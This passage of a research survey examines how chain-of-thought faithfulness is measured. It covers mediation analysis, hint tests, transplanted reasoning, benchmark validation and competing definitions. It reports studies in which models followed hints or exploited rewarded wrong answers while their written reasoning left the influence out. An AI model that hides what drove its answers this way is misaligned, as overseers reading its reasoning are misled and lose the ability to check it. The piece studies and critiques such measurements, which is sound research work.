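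They also gave all twelve models reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the results controlled effects, which departs from Pearl's usage because he defines no controlled indirect effect. On school maths, the indirect effect was 27.5 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.4 for its chat version, which was trained on human feedback. They suggest that such training may discourage faithful reasoning, but the effect was 57.8 points for ChatGPT, which they put in the same category. The effect can also depend on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's.

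Bao and colleagues sorted models into their four causal structures by holding either the instruction or the reasoning fixed and changing the other. In one experiment, they kept the reasoning a model had written under the normal instruction and changed the instruction by adding a remark that recommended a wrong answer. This measures a natural direct effect. In another, they kept the instruction and replaced numbers in the reasoning at random. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was as follows.

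| Condition | Long addition | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Misleading remark, same reasoning | 22.8% | 74.6% |
| Same instruction, random numbers in the reasoning | 76.4% | 1.8% |

On addition, the remark changed many answers without changing a word of the reasoning. On school maths, it had almost no direct effect, but the numbers in the reasoning had a very large one.

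Among 24 combinations of a model and a task, ten fit full connection, in which both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer. Five fit the common-cause pattern, five fit isolation and only four fit the causal chain. These labels depend on statistical significance, and so partly on sample size. For example, a misleading remark cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 1.7 points on 600 logic problems, which was significant, and by 2.5 points on a set of 204, which wasn't.

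The random numbers show that the text matters, but they don't measure the remark's indirect effect, because the remark would not have made the model write random numbers. To measure that effect, researchers have to use the reasoning the model writes when the remark is present.

### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

In a hint test, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied it to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and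 R1's was 19%.

Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These percentages exclude cases where the hint didn't work, which are usually the majority. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints moved twelve reasoning models to the hinted answer between 20.2% and 44.6% of the time, depending on the model.

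A hint test can show that a hint changed the model's answer and that the written reasoning didn't mention the hint, but not whether the hint affected the answer through that reasoning. The model might have picked the hinted answer at once and then written a justification for it. Or the hint might have changed which facts the model recalled and which objections it considered, so that the reasoning led it to the answer.

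Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to distinguish these possibilities. They tested three small models on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions, using three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, the answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option and, in worked examples, the correct options. The usual standard counts reasoning as unfaithful when the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. By that standard, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful in every combination of model, question set and hint.

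They then took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and placed it under the original prompt. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and question set, and every 95% confidence interval for this indirect effect excluded zero. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two question sets, while for Gemma-3-4B the direct effect was larger on two. In general, metadata hints affected the answer mostly directly, while black squares affected it mostly through the reasoning. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

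The indirect effects are somewhat weaker evidence against purely post-hoc reasoning than Zaman and Srivastava take them to be. If a model settles on B because of the hint and then writes a justification ending "so the answer is B", placing this text under the original prompt will probably make the model answer B too, because it can copy the conclusion. The indirect effect would be large even though the model settled on its answer before writing anything.

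Some of the reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. The language model used to detect mentions agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held.

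### Transplanting reasoning a piece at a time

Macar and colleagues reduced the problem of copied conclusions by transplanting only part of the reasoning. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B MMLU exam questions, each 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint increased how often the model gave the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

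They kept only the first sentence of this reasoning, placed it under the question with the hint removed, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The more of the hinted reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model didn't immediately reject the transplanted text, so the text's flaws can't have been obvious to it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the hint slightly biases a series of choices about what to recall, how to present it and when to reconsider, and these biases add up.

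The researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, which exaggerates the climb. Suppose a model with no hint answers B in 20% of its runs. If we pick a run that ended in B and restart it from later and later points, the share of restarts that end in B will on average rise from 20% towards 100%, because we picked a run that was heading for B. A fairer comparison would use reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Alternatively, the researchers could estimate the natural indirect effect by transplanting a random sample of all the reasoning written with the hint, including runs that did not end in the hinted answer.

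Another of their results covers all the reasoning they collected, so it doesn't depend on this selection. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint. This is good evidence that hints affect how the model reasons as well as what it concludes.

Similar influences occur without a deliberate hint. In experiments on job applications, Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same CV under names typical of Black or White women or men. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. However, the kinds of sentence that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men (a correlation of 0.25). In a regression across eight CVs, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. The regression is weaker evidence than a transplant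 because it only measures which sentences and decisions occur together. Its result was also significant for only five of the eight CVs.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of internal operations, and a few paragraphs can describe only some of what influenced the answer. They add that requiring the reasoning to mention the hint favours one factor just because the researchers chose it. A model could also pass the test by mentioning a hint that had no influence on its answer.

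They tried to test this idea by sampling more reasoning. If the model merely left the hint out for lack of room, they argue, it should appear in some other attempts. For each question, n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer and c is the number of those that mention the hint. The probability that at least one of k samples mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

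Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B scored close to 0.9 at 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, taking more samples changed all three models' scores little. Zaman and Srivastava see the rising scores as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

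The measure can't support that distinction, because it never falls as k increases, whatever the reason for the omissions. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its samples would score about 0.9 for 16 samples. One that mentioned it in 0.1% would score under 0.02, and its curve would look flat. The curves mainly reflect how often the model mentions each kind of hint. An overseer usually reads only one transcript, so a mention that would have appeared in another is of little help.

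Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes models more likely to mention the hints they follow. Anthropic found that reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so those models weren't leaving it out to be brief. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS models reasoned at greater length, they followed cues about as often but mentioned them more. The researchers couldn't tell whether the longer reasoning acknowledged the cue more seriously or just gave the judging model more text to find a mention in. In the same study, extra effort made little difference to how often DeepSeek V4 Pro followed a cue without mentioning it.

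Still, reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. The reasoning about Tom's pens isn't unfaithful just because it doesn't explain how the model learned to multiply. We need a way to tell harmless omissions from misleading ones, and the size of the indirect effect doesn't give us one.

### Why causing the answer isn't enough

Anthropic describes a model that has to say whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, which is wrong, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. Suppose that transplanting this argument under the original question makes the same model answer "fish". The argument would then be a cause of the answer, and correcting it might correct the answer. But a reader would think the model chose fish because of the medical evidence, when it would have chosen something else given the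 same evidence and no hint.

The text may accurately describe the step from argument to answer while hiding how the prompt produced the argument. People read written reasoning as an account of the whole route from question to answer, though a defender could say it describes only that last step. When it presents evidence for an option, it implies that the evidence led the model to that option. An omission is misleading if it makes this implication false, as leaving out the hint does but leaving out how the model learned to multiply does not. Researchers count only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer, which also addresses the complaint that they choose the hint arbitrarily.

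An influence that passes through the written reasoning can be harder for an overseer to spot than one that bypasses it. If a hint affects the answer directly, the reasoning may support one answer while the model gives another, and the overseer can notice the mismatch. When the hint biases the reasoning itself, the text and the answer match. Macar and colleagues point out that there may be no single lie to find, because the whole line of reasoning is slightly skewed.

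Some definitions of faithfulness overlook this. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call reasoning faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through the reasoning, which they write as:

P(A | Q, R) = P(A | R)

They train models to meet this condition and then stop the answer tokens from drawing directly on the question. With Llama-3.1-8B on a set of harder school science questions, this cut their measure of the direct effect from 0.324 to 0.008, while accuracy went from 86.2% to 86.8%. Some training examples pair a prompt containing a misleading hint with sound reasoning and the right answer. These examples train the model only to give the right answer after the sound reasoning, not to write sound reasoning when there is a hint, so the hint can still shape the written reasoning.

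In the worked example, if the hint had no direct influence on the answer, the probability of the hinted answer would be 0.20 with the original reasoning and 0.45 with the hinted reasoning. The model would then fully meet this definition. But the hint would still more than double the chance of the hinted answer, and a person reading the reasoning might never learn that there was a hint. Reasoning can therefore cause an answer, and even carry all of the prompt's influence on it, without being faithful.

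## How the tests perform when the cause is known

Researchers usually validate a test on cases where the right result is already known. They lack such cases for tests of written reasoning, because nobody can yet determine directly how a language model reached a given answer. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify this lack of ground truth as a central obstacle to judging whether a particular chain of thought is faithful.

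Running more intervention tests can't separate two mechanisms that respond identically to interventions, even if only one of them uses its text. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any detector that sees only those responses. The result is close to a truism, since a detector must give the same verdict on the same evidence. It applies to the checker and the bypasser, which both answer 7 however a researcher edits the sums about Tom's pens. To find out whether a test is right about such models, researchers need information about the cause from a source other than the test.

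### Two models with different reasons

One way to know what causes a model's answer is to plant the cause by editing the model. Zaman and Srivastava did this with pairs of edited models. In one pair, one copy learned that Rihanna is a researcher and the other learned that she is a lawyer, so both deny that she is a singer.

Their measure extends *diagnosticity*, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) used to compare tests of a simpler kind of explanation, one that gives each word of the input a score for its importance. Diagnosticity is how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. With importance scores, random numbers can serve as the unfaithful explanation. Random text can't pass for an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava used the other copy's explanation instead. They call the result *causal diagnosticity*.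 For n pairs of explanations, it is:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here d is 1 if the test scores the model's own explanation higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0 if it scores the other copy's explanation higher. Random scoring would give an average d of about 0.5.

Besides fact-checking, they used three tasks:

- **Analogy.** Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? One copy learns that the capital of France is Lyon, so it can answer "France" only because Paris is a city there. The other copy can also use the fact that Paris is the capital.
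- **Object counting.** How many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit? One copy learns that an apple is an animal and a dog is a fruit. Both copies should answer 2, but they count different things.
- **Multi-hop reasoning.** Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? One copy learns that Baldwin has 3 and the other that he has 4.

The first version of the study compared seven tests. Four came from Lanham and colleagues: early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing, and replacing the reasoning with filler tokens. *Simulatability* measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer. *CC-SHAP* checks whether the same words in the question mattered to both the answer and the explanation. The seventh, *counterfactual edits*, inserts a word into the question and checks whether a new explanation mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava later dropped this test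 because it needs a new explanation and so can't score the pair they had prepared.

### Two versions of the results

People cite this study for quite different conclusions. In its first version, all the tests often failed to beat chance, and paraphrasing was the most reliable. In the version published in November 2025, filler tokens performed best overall. The revised scores are below, first for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

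| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.561, 0.810 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.534, 0.859 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.590, 0.639 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.535, 0.430 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
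| CC-SHAP (reasoning before the answer) | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP (explanation after the answer) | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.345, 0.898 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.438, 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.501, 0.501 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.502, 0.512 |

The filler-token test did significantly better than chance in all eight cases. Early answering came second in Zaman and Srivastava's overall ranking, but it scored below 0.5 for both models on multi-hop questions, so it isn't reliable in general. The older, more pessimistic conclusion still fits most of the other tests. Adding mistakes, paraphrasing and the first kind of CC-SHAP together scored below 0.5 in 9 of 24 results.

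Paraphrasing went from first place to near the bottom mainly, it seems, because of a change in scoring. Let z be the probability of the model's answer with the explanation in place, and z′ its probability after the researchers corrupt the explanation. The first version scored the size of the change, |z − z′|, whichever way it went. The published version scores z − z′, so only a fall counts in an explanation's favour. (For paraphrasing, both versions subtract the result from 1, because there a change counts against the explanation.)

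Suppose corrupting a model's own explanation lowers the probability of "no" from 0.90 to 0.70, while corrupting the other copy's explanation raises it from 0.60 to 0.95. The first rule compares the size of the change in either direction, so the other copy's explanation scores higher, 0.35 to 0.20. The second rule compares the drop in probability and counts a rise as negative, so the model's own explanation scores higher, 0.20 to −0.35. With Qwen on object counting, the switch between rules came with a rise from 0.432 to 0.630 for the filler-token test and a fall from 0.609 to 0.425 for the paraphrasing test.

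The published rule is better, because if a model becomes more confident when an explanation is removed, that is no reason to think the explanation produced its answer. The published results are therefore the ones to use, though it is uncomfortable that the ranking of the tests can depend on how the sign of the change in confidence is treated.

Recording only whether the answer changed produced mostly ties again. Filler tokens then scored between 0.444 and 0.500 with Qwen. Simulatability, also a yes-or-no measure, scored around 0.5.

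### What the filler score measures

The success of filler tokens has a simple explanation, and it limits what the result can tell us. In one variant of the test, the researchers replaced each whole explanation with a single set of three dots. Zaman and Srivastava adopted this variant in their later work on hints because it had proved more reliable. After the replacement, the model sees the same text whichever explanation it started with, so z′ is the same for both. If the model gives the same answer with either explanation, the difference between their scores is:

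(z_own − z′) − (z_other − z′) = z_own − z_other

The dots cancel out, so the explanation that makes the model more confident in its answer ranks higher. The researchers could have measured that confidence without any dots. In the original variant, which replaces every character with a dot, the two rows of dots can differ in length, so the cancellation is only approximate.

In the main experiments, the "edit" was a sentence in the prompt that stated a new fact and told the model to use it. The models were also given ready-made explanations instead of writing their own. It isn't surprising that a model told that Rihanna is a researcher is surer of "no" after reading an explanation that says she is a researcher than after reading one that says she is a lawyer. A high score shows that the test can detect when an explanation clashes with what the model was told, which is useful, but not that it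 can tell whether an explanation affected the answer.

The bypasser's answer has the same probability with either explanation, so every text-editing test would give the two explanations equal scores and get 0.5 for causal diagnosticity. Yet a test that reported no dependence on either text would be exactly right. Causal diagnosticity measures only whether a test can identify the wrong reason, so a test gets no credit for detecting that a reason had no effect.

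The attempt to plant a cause may also fail. Zaman and Srivastava checked for this by comparing the probabilities each copy of a model assigned to the two explanations, assuming it should assign a higher one to its own. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models had already learned the real capitals too well. The analogy scores therefore mean little, including CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen.

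An editing method that changes the network's weights worked better on analogies and object counting but much worse on fact-checking. On the analogy and counting tasks, Qwen's own explanations often didn't reflect the edits. Either the explanations were unfaithful or the edits had failed, and the results don't show which.

### Expert labels

Shen and colleagues collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps that led them to that label.

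The experts couldn't see the real process, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Shen and colleagues list eight, the most common being skipped steps (24% of cases) and one-sided explanation (20%). They group the signs into two kinds, post-hoc reasoning and "spurious" chains, whose steps don't properly connect to the question or the answer.

They then compared eleven detection methods with the labels, using the F1 score. With P for the share of flagged chains that the experts also called unfaithful, and R for the share of unfaithful chains that the method flagged, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100. Averaging their results over the 16 combinations of model and question set gives:

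| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 32 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 34 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Adding mistakes | 45 |
| A language model judging each step | 55 |
| A language model judging the whole chain | 62 |

The other three methods use token probabilities, and Shen and colleagues report their scores only for the two open models. These methods averaged between 37 and 47, while random labels averaged 40 on the same chains.

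Random labels are a weak baseline, though. In the released data, 340 of the 1,304 labelled chains (26%) are unfaithful, so a detector that called every chain unfaithful would have a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of about 41 out of 100. Paraphrasing and early answering did no better. Adding mistakes averaged an F1 of 52 on algebra and between 40 and 46 elsewhere, and Shen and colleagues suggest that it works best where each step depends closely on the one before.

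Verdicts on single chains can also be unstable. Mohammad and colleagues tested six families of detector on nearly 15,000 chains. They attribute over 80% of the disagreement between a detector's verdicts to random variation between runs, and the rest to changes such as a new subject or a reworded chain. Averaging several runs makes a detector more consistent, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

### Labels and correctness

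Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, went back to the released labels and sorted the chains by whether the final answer was correct. The experts had called 45% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. Wrong answers account for 69% of all the unfaithful labels in the release. (The counts in Shen and colleagues' paper give 52%, so the paper and its data don't quite match.)

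Angdembay and colleagues scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is again chance. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't given the correct answers.

| Signal | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
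| A language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Knowing that an answer was wrong predicted the experts' labels at least as well as any automatic measure did. Only the judge did better. Among wrong answers, no automatic measure was detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

The step-removal result is stranger, because 0.349 is well *below* chance. The test deletes each of a chain's T steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer a:

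score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | whole chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

Chains that the experts called faithful and that reached correct answers had the lowest average score, 0.230, and unfaithful chains with correct answers had the highest, 0.405, even though a high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so deleting one changes little. This is the problem of backups again, and it is a good reason not to use step removal as a measure of faithfulness. But the labels may also be part of the problem, because the experts' most common reason for calling a chain unfaithful was that it skipped steps. A chain that skips steps will often depend more on each step it has, so the skipping could give it both a high score and an unfaithful label.

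Angdembay and colleagues checked the result without human labels by taking problems that two small models had got wrong and asking the models again with a hint towards the correct answer. They counted a chain as unfaithful if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared these chains with those from problems the model had solved unaided. Step removal again tended to rate the unfaithful chains as more faithful than the comparison chains, with scores of 0.389 and 0.251.

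This evidence is weaker than it looks. When the researchers reran the hinted problems without the hint, the models solved 59% of them, so many of the "hint-induced" answers may not have depended on the hint. The comparison problems were also easier for the models by design, and a model can more easily do without a step on an easy problem. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the experiment mostly reproduces their explanation and isn't independent proof that the test runs opposite to faithfulness.

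### Can a label reveal a cause?

The experts saw only transcripts, and the four imaginary models all write the same transcript about Tom's pens, so even the most careful expert would have to give all four the same label, presumably "faithful".

Shen and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 81 to 97 out of 100 between their experts, but only after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. This agreement shows that two people came to apply the criteria in the same way, not that the signs match the model's actual decision process. Shen and colleagues leave that question to future work.

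The labels also give language-model judges an advantage, because the judges and the experts both look for flaws in the same text. A text-editing test instead checks whether changing the text changes the answer. If a judge and a text-editing test disagree about a chain, we can't use the labels to decide which is right about the cause.

Even so, some transcripts contain evidence about causes. If the sums lead to 9 but the model answers 7, the answer probably didn't come from the sums. The labels may also track something inside the models. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's internal states and found that it could partly separate faithful from unfaithful chains among wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.67). A classifier that used only the text did no better than chance. However, the model had just processed the finished chain, so its states may reflect features of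 the text that the text-only classifier missed. The corresponding result for Qwen wasn't significant.

The experts could probably also see whether each answer was correct, which may have biased their judgments. Experts who see a wrong answer may look for bad steps and mistake one for a break in the reasoning. But if a model writes "3 × 4 = 14" and uses that result to reach the answer 9, its reasoning is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

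### Scoring only the correct answers

Testing only the questions that a model originally answered correctly can also distort a result. This restriction is reasonable because it makes a wrong answer after an edit easier to attribute to the edit. But Pan and Pan show that it can change the score, even for a single model. Bentham and colleagues found a different accuracy confound when they compared models.

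Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let A be 1 if the model responds to the edit as expected and 0 if it doesn't. The score over all questions is the average of A, written E[A]. The score over correctly answered questions is E[AC] / E[C], because AC is 1 only when both are. The gap between them is:

E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

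The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when A and C tend to occur together and negative when each is less likely when the other occurs. The formula follows from algebra, without assumptions about how the model works.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. It responds to the edit as expected on 30 of those 50 and on 20 of the other 50, so its score is 50% over all questions and 60% over the correct ones. The covariance between answering correctly and responding as expected is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.50, the share of questions answered correctly, gives 0.10, the 10-percentage-point gap between the two scores.

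Pan and Pan tested models on arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the expected answer to every edited version. GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of 1,000 original problems right. It gave the expected answer to the edited version 50.7% of the time overall, and 58.1% of the time when its original answer had been correct. The gap between these last two rates was 7.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For two more accurate models, it was 2.4 and 1.6 points and wasn't statistically significant.

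This is partly because harder problems make both kinds of success less likely. Differences in the number of operations the researchers could edit accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and Pan and Pan don't explain the rest.

However, they edited the problem and had the model solve it again, rather than editing the model's written steps. A is therefore close to a second measure of whether the model can do this sort of arithmetic, since a model that can solve a problem can usually solve a slightly different one. The 7.4 points are good evidence that selecting correct answers matters, but they don't estimate the bias in a test that edits written reasoning.

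In such a test, the bias could run the other way. Suppose A means that the model follows a planted error to the answer it implies. Of 100 questions, the model originally answers 80 correctly and follows the error on 16 of them. It also follows the error on 12 of the remaining 20, where it is less able to recover. It therefore follows the error on 28% of all questions but 20% of those it originally answered correctly, a gap of −8 points. Jia and Mu used only questions the model had answered correctly, so their figures may understate how often it would follow an error on questions in general.

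Pan and Pan recommend scoring every chain when the expected response is known for all of them. The expected response is seldom known for every chain in ordinary prose, and when it isn't, they advise researchers to state which questions they kept.

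## Definitions of faithful reasoning compared on hard cases

Two researchers can agree about everything a model did in an experiment and still disagree about whether its reasoning was faithful, because they define faithfulness differently. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires an accurate account of the reasoning process but includes no procedure for checking accuracy. Later researchers have supplied procedures, and some now use the procedure as the definition. The simplest procedure is a count. For example, Wang and colleagues base part of their faithfulness score on the share of 500 answers that change when an ellipsis replaces the reasoning.

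### A drop in the answer's probability

*LIFT* scores a step by how much less likely the original answer becomes when something else takes the step's place:

faithfulness(step i) = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a the original answer and r the original reasoning. The reasoning r⁽ⁱ⁾ is r with step i replaced by an irrelevant fact, and in the main version the model then writes a new ending. A score of s means the answer has become eˢ times less likely, so a score of 0.7 means its probability has roughly halved.

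This is a well-defined measure of an intervention's effect. It needs no human labels, and it detects shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same. *LIFT* also chooses the replacement more carefully than most, picking a fact from the same general subject as the step and having the model reword it in the step's own style. A model that follows only the style of its reasoning would therefore hardly react, and would score near zero.

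*LIFT* also trains models to score higher. Mistral-7B's average score on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions rose from 0.07 to 0.72. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but its margins of error suggest otherwise for this model. Accuracy was lower than the baseline on school maths (41% ± 2 compared with 50% ± 5) and higher on StrategyQA (84% ± 2 compared with 77% ± 4).

A higher score after this training may not mean that a model's ordinary answers depend more on its text. The training examples contain an irrelevant fact followed by reasoning that the fact disrupted. *LIFT* leaves out low-scoring examples, in which the model typically ignored the fact or corrected itself. Training on the rest could raise the score of a model that checks its text by making it worse at noticing irrelevant steps. *LIFT* also discards examples that score above 8 because their text is usually incoherent,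 so the highest scores don't belong to the most faithful reasoning.

### A consistent stance that an argument can change

A model can argue for one answer and then give another. A fall in probability doesn't reveal this mismatch, so *RFEval* also requires the output to be *stance-consistent*. A passage's *stance* is the answer it supports. An output is stance-consistent if each part (the reasoning, any further explanation and the answer) either keeps the stance of what came before or identifies a specific error in it.

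The experimenter then begins the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer and lets the model continue. The argument has *causal influence* if the stance of either the later reasoning or the answer differs from the original. With o for the original output, o′ for the output after the planted argument, χ for consistency and κ for causal influence, the reasoning is faithful when:

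χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

*RFEval* applied this definition to twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, counting only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original stance. Overall, 50.3% of outputs met the definition. Model scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Scores were far lower on code (24.2%) and maths (28.1%) than on legal questions (70.2%). Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, often because the model changed its position without explaining what was wrong with the earlier one.

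*RFEval* found no significant correlation between accuracy and these scores (0.09) after controlling for differences between models and tasks. Training mattered more. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because a version of MiMo-7B trained only with reinforcement learning scored 58.7%.

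The consistency requirement matters when a planted argument changes the model's answer to one the argument doesn't support. Suppose the argument is a chatty paragraph concluding that Tom has 9 pens, and the style-follower responds by guessing 2. Counting changed answers would classify this as using the text. *RFEval* would not, because the text supports 9 and the model never explains why it answered 2.

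However, the causal requirement can count reasoning as unfaithful because the model correctly rejected the planted argument. If the model says exactly what is wrong with that argument and returns to its original answer, its output is consistent, but κ is 0 because neither its later reasoning nor its answer has changed stance. On a true-or-false question, a model can pass only if its own reasoning or its answer switches to the planted side. *RFEval* found that a lack of causal influence was a less common reason for failure than inconsistency, so this problem affects only some of the results.

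### Success on similar problems

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, were looking for good worked examples to put in prompts. Keeping every example with a right answer also keeps bad reasoning that happened to reach it. They therefore require *transfer invariance*, which means that the reasoning for one problem should also work on others with the same logical structure:

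P(Y = yᵢ | do(R = rᵢ), X = xᵢ) ≈ P(Y = yⱼ | do(R = rᵢ), X = xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the original problem, rᵢ its reasoning and yᵢ its correct answer, and xⱼ is a similar problem with the correct answer yⱼ. In practice, a language model turns the reasoning into a short program and substitutes the numbers from xⱼ. The researchers run the program and keep the example if enough of the results are correct.

Suppose a model solves the problem about Tom's pens by writing "3 + 4 = 7". The answer is right, but if Tom has 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 3, the same method gives 4 + 6 = 10 instead of 21. It makes sense to reject this example if we want to teach a good method. With Qwen2.5-7B, examples that passed the check on three similar problems led to 65.3% accuracy on the hardest maths set, compared with 58.1% for examples chosen only for their right answers. But the advantage disappeared when the check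 required five similar problems, which reduced the number of surviving examples from 4,239 to 2,417. Accuracy then fell to 56.3%.

Transfer invariance is the wrong test of faithfulness. The program produces the new answers, so the check can't show whether the model used the method it wrote down. All four imaginary models pass because they wrote the same two correct sums. Ye and colleagues accept that passing isn't sufficient for faithfulness but consider it necessary. It doesn't seem necessary either, because a model that really did add 3 and 4, and said so, would have faithfully reported a bad method.

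### Predicting answers to altered questions

Explanations are supposed to help us to predict what would have happened if things had been different. *Simulatability* makes this the definition. In the version used by Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a second model called the simulator reads a question x, the first model's reasoning r and its answer y. It then predicts the first model's answer y′ to an altered question x′. With g for the simulator's prediction, the score is:

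F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

They also run the simulator without the reasoning. They count the reasoning as helpful if only the simulator that saw it predicts correctly, and as misleading if only the simulator that didn't see it does. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) likewise measures faithfulness by the improvement that the reasoning brings.

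This definition can be applied without access to a model's internals, and it doesn't require the model's reasons to be good. A model that defers to a professor can still count as faithful, as long as an observer can tell from its text that it would otherwise have answered differently.

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that makes the simulator right. When the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote it to state what had influenced the answer, and then trained on the rewritten version. For questions with a hint, they measured the results with the G-mean:

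G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as uninfluenced. A simulator that never reports influence scores zero, even if hints rarely influence answers.

The training was very effective for hints. On logic questions, gpt-oss-120b's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four question sets, that improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning.

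The training also generalised unevenly. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% with hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with hints against one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on hints also did not help with the general alterations. The models seem to have learned to report only certain kinds of influence.

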